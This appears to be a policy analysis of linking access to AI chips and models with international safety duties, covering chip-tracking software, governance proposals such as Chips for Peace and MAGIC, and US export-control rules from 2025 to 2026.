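Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, belongs to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, as Eastland notes. On 30 November, Nvidia nevertheless announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, they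 would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of the total.

The software's proof of identity works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That excludes the H100, although Transformer mentions a successful demonstration on that chip. TecnoAndroid also notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts remote access, but enforcing it requires checking customers as well as chips.

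For a safety coalition, the biggest limitation of location checks is that a member can break its duties without moving any chips. A government could skip its tests or train a forbidden model in an approved data centre and still pass every check. The checks mainly protect the access premium by making it harder for outsiders to obtain chips through a member.

Neither Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software nor Huizenga's text gives the supplier a way to withdraw access. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change how it works, a choice meant to calm fears of hidden back doors. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

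If chips stopped working without a regularly renewed permit, access to them could be withdrawn almost as easily as hosted access. But a hacker who gained control of the permit system could shut down a member's data centres, and so could a supplier during an unrelated dispute. Buyers would therefore have good reason to prefer a slightly worse chip that didn't need a permit.

### Can members trust the supplier?

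A member that reorganises its hospitals or tax offices around a foreign model risks losing access to it for reasons unrelated to safety. A suspension of model access in June 2026 showed allies of the United States that this risk is real.

A supplier may withdraw access because of its own domestic politics. *Linkage Politics* models bargains that link domestic and international cooperation, and finds that a breach in one can cause the other to break down. The Korea Times reported that support for the chip bills grew in November 2026 after an American election and a controversy about Nvidia's chief executive. Foreign customers had no influence over the election or the controversy.

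Arbitrary withdrawal also weakens the incentive to comply, because a member that expects to lose access whatever it does has less reason to earn it. Suppose that d is 0.5 and that the supplier might end the whole arrangement without cause in any period. The linked agreement then holds only if members think the chance of this is no more than one in eight per period. Suppliers can reduce this fear in several ways, but each has a drawback.

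**Written criteria** tell members what counts as a breach. Without them, members may not know whether they would lose access, as Nvidia's new conditions show. In November, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would lose their status if they did not enrol. The later rule for neoclouds came without a timetable or stated penalties.

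Clear criteria for withdrawing access limit the supplier's discretion. The supplier can no longer threaten withdrawal to win a trade dispute, and it may have to keep supplying a member that does something dangerous that the criteria don't cover. An emergency clause can allow suspension in such cases, but the supplier could abuse it unless each suspension expired after a short time.

**A notice period** gives a member time to correct a mistake or find another supplier, but it also lets a deliberate violator keep its access for longer. At d = 0.5, a violator loses 9 and gains 7 under the linked agreement, which leaves a surplus of 2 to deter cheating. One more period of access is worth 2.5 today, so notice can last up to 80% of a period. If a period is a year, nine months' notice would be safe, but a full year would make cheating worthwhile. A coalition could limit what a violator gains during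 the notice period by freezing new chip deliveries at once while existing services continued.

**Independent findings of breach** stop the supplier from acting as both accuser and judge. There is a precedent in trade law. Limão describes how the World Trade Organization authorised Ecuador to ignore its intellectual-property obligations to the European Union, in retaliation for the EU's policy on banana imports. Ecuador could punish a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another, but only after making its case.

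A supplier that has to persuade a panel loses time and may have to reveal how it discovered the breach. If the evidence came from spying, the supplier might prefer to let the violator go unpunished. At d = 0.5, the panel has to confirm at least 78% of real breaches, or members would gain by cheating. A panel that demanded near-certainty could easily fall short of this, especially for secret training runs, but accepting weak evidence would punish innocent members and bring back the fear of arbitrary withdrawal.

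**Staged delivery** limits what either side can lose. If a member is to receive 100,000 chips in ten equal shipments and cheats after the third, it keeps 30,000 and forgoes 70,000. If the supplier breaks its word at that point, the member still has 30,000 working chips. The supplier gives up some early sales and has to check compliance before each shipment, while the member has to build data centres without being sure it can fill them. The schedule also can't have a final shipment, because a member that expects no more chips has no deliveries left to lose. Deliveries of each generation of chips would therefore have to be followed by deliveries of the next.

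A member that keeps its chips can still run open-weight models on them if the supplier cuts off everything else. The coalition can allow some of this protection. In the example with d = 0.5, only 60% of the benefit has to be revocable, so members could keep up to 40% permanently and still do better by honouring their safety duties. A coalition might therefore provide enough chips to keep essential services running and offer its most advanced models only through hosted access.

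## What bundles of AI access and safety duties have been proposed?

Stafford and Trager's preliminary working paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a bargain between two states in a technology race. The leader shares some of its technology, and the laggard gives up pursuing the most powerful kind. Such a bargain can fail if a member cheats or the supplier stops delivering, and the paper models both dangers. Its title refers to the IAEA's combination of civilian nuclear assistance and inspections.

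### The leader's offer and the laggard's choice

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, a state can pay for research, which may produce one more discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that advances the frontier might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains and the other state loses in every period. A state also gets the full benefit of an ordinary discovery that only it has, and half the benefit of one that both have.

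The leader offers to hand over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same until the breakthrough. In return, the laggard does no research. If either state breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and both are free to race. Under the deal, the laggard learns about as fast as it would through its own research, at no cost, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. But the laggard accepts that it will lose the race.

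In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and causes accidents that lower each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period. One frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. The chances in the second column follow from these numbers.

| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | Would it accept the deal? | Would the leader keep sharing? |
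|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

The deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. One that is three behind has almost no chance, so the leader only has to weigh the benefit of keeping a discovery to itself against the accidents that could follow if the laggard returned to research. Keeping the discovery is worth 0.45 a period more to the leader than sharing it, while the accidents would lower the leader's payoff by only 0.25 a period.

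Agreement can be easier when losing the race is worse. In this example, if losing did 1 unit of harm a period instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share at any gap. More harmful accidents can also make agreement easier. If the laggard's research did the leader more than 0.45 units of harm a period, the leader would keep sharing to stop it, even with an enormous lead. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two states will race whatever the gap.

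Sharing too much could also restart the race. If the leader in the example handed over one extra discovery, the laggard would be only one behind and would do better to race. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only once it has caught up with the leader. Technology transfers that helped it catch up could add a second source of danger.

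### Why a laggard may want something it can keep

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays the laggard cash to stop its research. Each discovery the leader makes then widens the gap, until the leader can stop paying without risking a serious race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls that far behind, and a leader that expects this has no reason to start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Each method works in some cases where the other fails.

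A leader could instead let the laggard use its models without revealing how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option only in passing, but it seems closer to a cash payment than to sharing knowledge. The laggard could use the models but would fall further behind in its ability to build them, and the leader could withdraw hosted access at once. A capable rival may therefore hold out for chips or technical knowledge that would still be useful if the deal collapsed.

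The deal can survive even when one side cannot observe the other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would expose the research and end the sharing. If accidents are likely or costly, or if the breakthrough is far off, the laggard is better off complying. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck if the leader goes too long without a new discovery and has none left to hand over.

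The model has only two players, and its logic does not extend easily to a large coalition. A country with no prospect of building frontier AI does not threaten the leader's position, so the leader would have little reason to offer it anything. In the model, the leader also accepts no safety duty of its own, and the game ends with the breakthrough, which is when a real laggard would probably worry most about how the winner would treat it.

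### From common standards to a global halt

Many scholars have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for international AI governance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, which found seven institutional models in proposals for such governance, with the IAEA among the most common examples.

The proposals differ most in how much they require of members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new organisation to certify that a country's AI rules meet international standards. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies exchange chips and other benefits for safety regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) proposes an IAEA-like agency that would also spread AI's benefits. Belfield also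 proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

Two other proposals would stop most frontier development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one international laboratory to build advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement to halt work on superintelligence until researchers can build it safely.

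| Design | What members get | What members must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Trade in goods that use AI, and possibly chips | Regulate civilian AI and restrict trade with uncertified countries | A new international organisation |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, subsidised models, computing capacity or cash | Regulate dangerous models and keep them from outsiders | Central inspectors, other members and intelligence agencies |
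| MAGIC | Results from the joint laboratory | Ban all other advanced AI development | The members |
| MIRI's agreement | Supervised compute and help with costs | Halt work towards superintelligence and open large chip clusters to checks | Inspectors, auditors and intelligence agencies |
| Partnership of mid-sized economies | Models that the members build together | Contribute compute, energy, data or researchers | The partners |

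The partnership in the last row is Abecassis and colleagues' plan for countries that cannot build frontier AI alone. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey explain that it could begin with a small group and expand as its institutions matured. For example, Sweden might contribute low-carbon power and researchers while others contributed more compute. Members would decide together how to train the models, but they would not have to accept any particular safety duty.

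Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would deny its adversaries chips and offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he again argued for withholding chips from China and using AI to strengthen democracies. The conditions for joining this coalition are mainly political, and a country could presumably meet them without testing any AI models.

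### How the designs would be enforced

Harack distinguishes basic from strong enforcement in a 2024 presentation of the certification plan, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Under basic enforcement, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries, while under strong enforcement it must put the restrictions into domestic law before it can be certified. In the earlier trade-ban example, a member gained 1 by continuing to trade with the last outsider. Under strong enforcement, that member would have to change its own law to keep trading, and might lose its certification.

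In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say the certification plan could start with only a few major countries, and they are confident that others would follow. They may be right if the first few buy a large share of other countries' exports. But a small group that banned trade with the rest of the world could lose more than it gained, as the three founders did in the trade-ban example.

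The certifying organisation would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain AI practices, while others allow them under conditions. An agreement written for one approach does not easily apply to the other. Reporting rules also differ in whether they specify who receives a report, what triggers it, when it is due and the penalty for not filing. The organisation would have to decide whether a reporting duty with no deadline or penalty was good enough.

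This plan could fail to cover government AI projects, because it excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. O'Keefe has a similar worry about his own design, which works best if private companies do most frontier development, since governments may find it harder to regulate themselves.

MAGIC would rely on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations outside the joint laboratory, and lowering the limit as training became more efficient. Members would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that had not signed and from signatories that broke the rules.

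MIRI's agreement would allow inspections within 24 hours when there were credible concerns. It would ban members' citizens from helping with prohibited research anywhere in the world, and pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping neutralise its large chip clusters. Any country that then moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and eventually the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

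### Do they show that joining would pay?

O'Keefe says the benefits must compensate countries for the burden of regulation, but he doesn't estimate either. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows what an attractive system of benefit-sharing would look like. His proposal is still fairly plausible for countries without frontier developers, because the duties apply only to models with dangerous capabilities. Such a country would have little to regulate, so a modest reward might be enough.

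The supplier also has to find the deal worthwhile. In the ten-country game, a newcomer that pays for safety gives every other country a benefit of 3, but needs a premium of 4 to join. A single supplier would lose 1 by paying that premium in cash, but would gain 2 by offering model access that costs 1 to provide and is worth 5 to the newcomer. Of the benefits on O'Keefe's list, subsidised model access therefore seems better for the supplier than cash or reserved computing capacity, at least while the newcomer cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

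Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols, though they do not propose a single treaty. They also warn that benefit-sharing could be redundant if markets will soon spread the same benefits anyway. In that case the premium would be close to zero. They suggest funding basic digital infrastructure in poorer countries immediately because it carries little risk. That is a good reason to provide it, but once a coalition has given the infrastructure unconditionally, it cannot use it as an inducement later.

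Belfield points to the growth of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, yet 92% of UN members now belong to it. This suggests that an AI agency could start small. But it is little evidence that countries would accept heavy safety duties in return for AI access, because India, Israel and Pakistan all belong to the agency without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

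Members of MAGIC would have to stop their own advanced AI projects at once, but they would receive most of the benefits much later, after its laboratory had produced AI that was safe enough to use. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific and medical breakthroughs. They call these benefits an incentive to join but do not estimate their value or assess the plan's political feasibility.

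Suppose the duty has a net cost of 4 a year from the start, and the benefits begin five years later. To offset this cost, the benefits must be worth about 6.8 a year for a government with a discount factor of 0.9, and 128 a year for one with a discount factor of 0.5. A consortium like MAGIC would probably need to offer something sooner, such as access to existing models.

MIRI says membership should be "economically worthwhile" but gives no figures either. Members might give up less by sharing compute during a halt, because they could use chips that companies would otherwise have used to train larger models for medicine or education instead. But this seems unlikely to compensate the United States or China for giving up the most valuable systems they hoped to build.

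For those two countries, the agreement depends much more on beliefs about risk. MIRI argues that one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that agreed would have good reason to stop even without a reward, provided its rival stopped too, but access to more compute would probably not persuade a government that disagreed. The reward matters more for smaller countries, and MIRI wants the founders to pay most of the early monitoring costs so that those countries can join cheaply.

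### Access does not make a model safe

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that access to foreign models does not reduce the risks that come from the models themselves. Developers have to address those risks during training and testing, for example by rewarding honesty and not reinforcing bad behaviour. A country that only uses the finished model has no say in how they do this.

A linked agreement is meant to improve safety through the duty rather than the access, so it works only if the duty applies to AI developers. O'Keefe's plan meets this condition because it would require the United States to regulate its own companies.

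A coalition could also reward members with a say in testing models and deciding when to release them. The partnership of mid-sized economies would give members the most influence of this kind. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that shared control would not automatically make its developers put safety first. The partnership might also face pressure to catch up quickly because it would have so much less compute than the United States.

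### Exclusion may push rivals to build alone

A country shut out of an AI coalition may decide to build its own supply chain. O'Keefe warns that his plan would be seriously weakened if China produced advanced chips independently and did not join. China would no longer need the coalition's chips, and it could sell its own to other countries that refused the safety duties.

Stafford and Trager's example shows why an outsider might continue its research even if it could not reach the breakthrough first. A laggard that is far behind spends 1 on each period of research and bears 0.25 in expected accidents, but the discoveries it is likely to make bring future benefits worth about 3.4 at the example's discount factor of 0.95. Exclusion alone would therefore not stop it.

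MIRI replies that the chip supply chain, which depends on a few firms such as TSMC and ASML, is extremely hard to copy. China is trying to replicate each step, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. If China, the United States and their allies were all members, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make the best chips.

That reply is good for an agreement that includes China, but weaker for a coalition of democracies that excludes it, because China is the country most able to build its own supply chain. Such a coalition would have to hope that its lead lasts long enough for China to accept its terms. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and says the world may again need agreements that cross ideological divides, as it did during the Cold War.

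Belfield addresses a related objection, that inspectors cannot control AI because it is intangible software. He accepts that this may be true of a trained model, but points out that training one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. His answer supports checks on large training runs, but it does not help once a developer has published the model's weights.

### Rules written by the supplier

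Countries may reject a fair safety duty if they think it mainly serves to preserve another country's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The same review warns that a club of technologically advanced states could create or deepen global inequality.

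The American and Soviet negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally concentrated on stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons, including some of the superpowers' own allies, objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. From 1967, the superpowers added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Stafford and Trager regard these promises as essential to the treaty's acceptance. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States intended to offer technology in exchange for joining the treaty, noting that it was also willing to help some countries that stayed outside.

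O'Keefe wants recipient countries to lead in deciding which benefits they need, and suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Dennis and colleagues also call for poorer countries to have a voice in AI governance, and warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to force policies on weaker ones. Giving recipient countries this say might mean a coalition has to accept lighter duties, but it would also learn what each country wants from it before signing.

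Wider consultation would not settle the relationship between the leading powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and how restraint would benefit them all.

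## What did the United States ask for in return for AI chips?

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States attached several sets of conditions to its exports of advanced AI chips. Most were meant to keep the chips away from China or to bring investment and customers to American companies. None required a country to test AI models or limit their development.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

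In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups. The United States' 18 favoured allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries formed a middle group, each with a limited allocation.

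BIS measured the allocations in total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit values, because it runs twice as fast on them.

These were the main ways for chips to reach a country in the middle group:

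| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default allocation, per country up to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Allocation for a government that gave security commitments | 1.6 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national data-centre operator, per country by the end of 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

A second kind of approval let companies from the United States and its favoured allies build data centres in many countries, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group.

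The third row of the table is an example of issue linkage between governments. The Biden White House said a government could double its country's chip allocation by aligning its policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with US policies.

The access premium would have varied with each country's plans. A country that wanted 30,000 H100s would have gained nothing from a larger allocation, because the default already covered its needs. One that wanted 60,000 would have gained 10,000, and one that wanted 150,000 would have gained 50,000. The offer therefore put the most pressure on countries with the largest AI ambitions, where pressure is probably most important for a safety agreement. But small orders and approved operators' chips did not count towards the allocation, so a country could have attracted large American data centres without its government promising anything.

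Approved operators had to protect their data centres against intruders and hackers, and the rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The commitments did not include testing AI models. Protecting weights from theft is a safety duty, but it does not make a model behave safely for legitimate users.

Many countries in the middle group had been buying chips freely, so the default allocation was a loss for them. Poland and Switzerland both objected to being left out of the favoured group. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the offer.

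### Chips for the Gulf

Donald Trump's administration negotiated with Gulf states separately. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. Under it, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States, Ata reports in *Major US boost for UAE*. Approvals for the UAE to receive chips depended on that commitment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

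In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In return, the companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the UAE what it called "enhanced favorable treatment" by moving it into a group of trusted partners that had never included an Arab country. The bureau's reasons were the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology.

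The new status did not open the UAE to unrestricted chip sales. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that only approved organisations could receive advanced chips without a licence, and only if every end user was also approved. The list included:

- **UAE government agencies**, but not state-owned companies.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.
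- **G42 and Core42**, for 270 days. To remain on the list after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

Other companies in the UAE can apply too. BIS reviews each request within 30 days and considers whether the company can comply with its rules and has done so in the past. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, the two Emirati companies lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. This deadline lets the United States stop further deliveries if the two companies break the rules. But a company could pass this review without testing a model, and one of the two ways to stay on the list is to change its nationality.

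The matching investment probably costs the UAE much less than its headline value. If the UAE invested $10 billion in American data centres at a return of 6%, when it could have earned 8% elsewhere, it would give up $200 million a year. It might give up nothing if the American investment was as good as the alternatives. In return for chips, the UAE mainly contributes to the American economy, whereas in the environmental models, existing members offer an outsider something valuable so that it will contribute to a public good.

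G42's behaviour suggests that access to chips can change what a foreign company does. In late 2023 its chief executive said that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 had close ties to Chinese suppliers, so this was a sacrifice. Removing the hardware was also easier to check than compliance with many safety duties would be, because an inspector can see whose equipment is in a data centre.

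### Full-stack packages

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign customers American AI with government support. Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 and asked groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages with five parts:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- measures to protect the models and systems, including cybersecurity
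- applications for uses such as health care, education and farming

In each proposal, companies must name the target countries, state who will build, own and operate the data centres, and specify the federal help they want. The proposal must also comply with American rules on exports, foreign investment and end users. The Commerce Department selects proposals after consulting other agencies, and the selected companies can seek federal support such as loans and guarantees.

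These criteria apply to the companies that sell the package. A foreign government does not have to adopt a safety law to receive one, though it may have to satisfy the usual export controls. The fourth part comes closest to a safety duty, but a security team could prevent anyone from stealing a model without checking whether the model would help a user design a weapon.

A subsidised package might make a later safety agreement harder to negotiate. Suppose a country values access to American chips and models at 5 and counts a safety duty as a net loss of 4. It would accept the duty to get access. But if it already has a package worth 3 that it expects to keep whatever it does, a safety agreement would add only 2, and it would refuse. The United States could avoid this by making upgrades and new chips conditional on the duty, but the country could reasonably complain that the terms had changed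 after it had built its systems around American products.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chip factories to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the first countries to sign its declaration. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The members said they would reduce risky dependence on single suppliers, coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding.

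Some members of Pax Silica supply goods that American companies cannot easily replace, such as South Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking materials. An AI safety coalition would need members like these, who could in principle ask the United States for something in return, including safety duties for American developers. But their commitments in Pax Silica concern supply chains and investment, and none covers model testing.

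Membership also did not guarantee favourable treatment. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the same rule also disrupted Israeli chip designers, because companies based in Israel could not qualify for one of the two kinds of approval that designers need. Members of a coalition have little reason to accept further duties if they can lose access while keeping the commitments they have already made.

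### The November 2026 rule

BIS set out its current approach in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Interim final rules take effect before the public can comment on them. Earlier controls mostly covered chip shipments, but the new rule also covers who uses those chips remotely, wherever they are.

#### The threshold of 12 million

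An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore.

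BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and resources as a single system. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If the sites are not linked, each is counted separately at 6.3 million and falls under it. A company could therefore stay under the threshold by renting a little less than 750 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. But at that limit, the million H100-equivalents that IFP expected China to use remotely in 2026 would take more than 1,300 separate data centres.

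Even 750 H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is more than twice the limit Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for training runs outside their international laboratory, but only about a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

The threshold is lower than the one for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the earlier rule allowed companies to export more than twice as much without a licence.

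#### The duty to check customers

Exporters have to find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This encourages operators to keep good records, because those that refuse to answer may be unable to buy more chips.

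Data centre operators also have to check beyond their direct customers. Holland & Knight explain that the rule can apply when a permitted company uses a data centre to train models for a Chinese company. This may be hard for an operator to discover, since the customer's contracts with others are usually confidential.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre begins to serve restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies had been trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rule. An early contract would not secure that capacity for long, because the operator would still need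 a licence to honour it.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose. An inspector might struggle to confirm that the chips have no other use, because they could run video recommendations during the day and train a model at night.

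#### Five countries and the UAE

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if nobody from a restricted country will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Chips sent to about 40 other countries already needed such a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Recipients in the five new countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom.

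BIS decides on the other applications case by case. According to The National Law Review (2026), it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. This is the closest the rule comes to issue linkage, because a government can improve its companies' access to chips by strengthening its export controls or cooperating more on enforcement. The rule does not specify how much improvement would be enough, which makes it harder for a government to know what it would gain.

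BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from such a country, require more licences for chips or downgrade the country's status under American export controls. The import restrictions resemble Nordhaus's tariff on countries outside a climate club, except that they would punish a country for letting chips reach China.

Holland & Knight list the UAE among the destinations with a new licence requirement, except for deals that involve only approved organisations. But Mondaq describes almost the same arrangement in the July rule, so November's change probably did more to make the legal wording firmer than to place a new demand on the UAE.

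#### Doubts about the rule

The rule may exceed BIS's powers. BIS used to advise companies that export controls did not cover services providing computing power, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court struck down the part of the rule covering remote access, Chinese companies could go back to renting chips abroad while shipments remained restricted.

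The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule but did not write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the attribution as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder whether the rule will last.

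### Three kinds of condition

| Arrangement | Security against diversion | Commercial or strategic alignment | Testing or limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Secure data centres, aligned export controls | Clean energy policy, limits on where operators could build | None, though allocations limited compute |
| Gulf agreements | Approved users, security and reporting | Investment in the United States, becoming a US company | None |
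| AI Exports Program | Compliance with export controls, protected systems | Buying American technology together | None |
| Pax Silica | Protection of sensitive technology | Supply chains and investment | None |
| November 2026 rule | Customer checks, licences, help with enforcement | Lighter rules for American-owned recipients | None for recipients |

The last column needs some qualification. BIS wants the November rule to stop companies from restricted countries using American chips to train advanced models, and it cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the dangers. If the rule works, it will slow AI development in China. But it limits AI development only in countries outside the arrangement. A company in the UAE or Malaysia could pass every customer check and then release an untested model.

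Security against diversion still helps a safety coalition because it protects the premium. In the ten-country game, members need a premium of 4 to stay. If a quarter of a benefit worth 5 leaks to outsiders, the premium falls to 3.75, which is too small. Customer checks that reduce leakage to 5% raise it to 4.75. Members still stay if the checks reduce each member's gain by 0.5, leaving 4.25, but the coalition fails if they reduce it by 1, leaving 3.75.

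The checks also have a free-rider problem. A member that skips them saves the whole 0.5, while the extra leakage reduces the premium for everyone. Operators in Malaysia may gain by renting to a Chinese company even if American developers, and other countries that gave something in return for access, would rather they didn't. This may be why BIS puts the burden on exporters and threatens lenient governments instead of relying on goodwill.

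Commercial conditions are harder to reconcile with a safety agreement, because they use up part of the same premium. Suppose access is worth 10 to a country, which spends 1 on customer checks and loses 2 by investing in the United States instead of elsewhere. The remaining 7 is enough for the country to accept a safety duty that would leave it 4 worse off. If the United States asked for so much investment that the country lost 6 instead of 2, only 3 would remain, and the country would refuse the safety duty. A supplier that wants testing as well as investment may have to ask for less investment.

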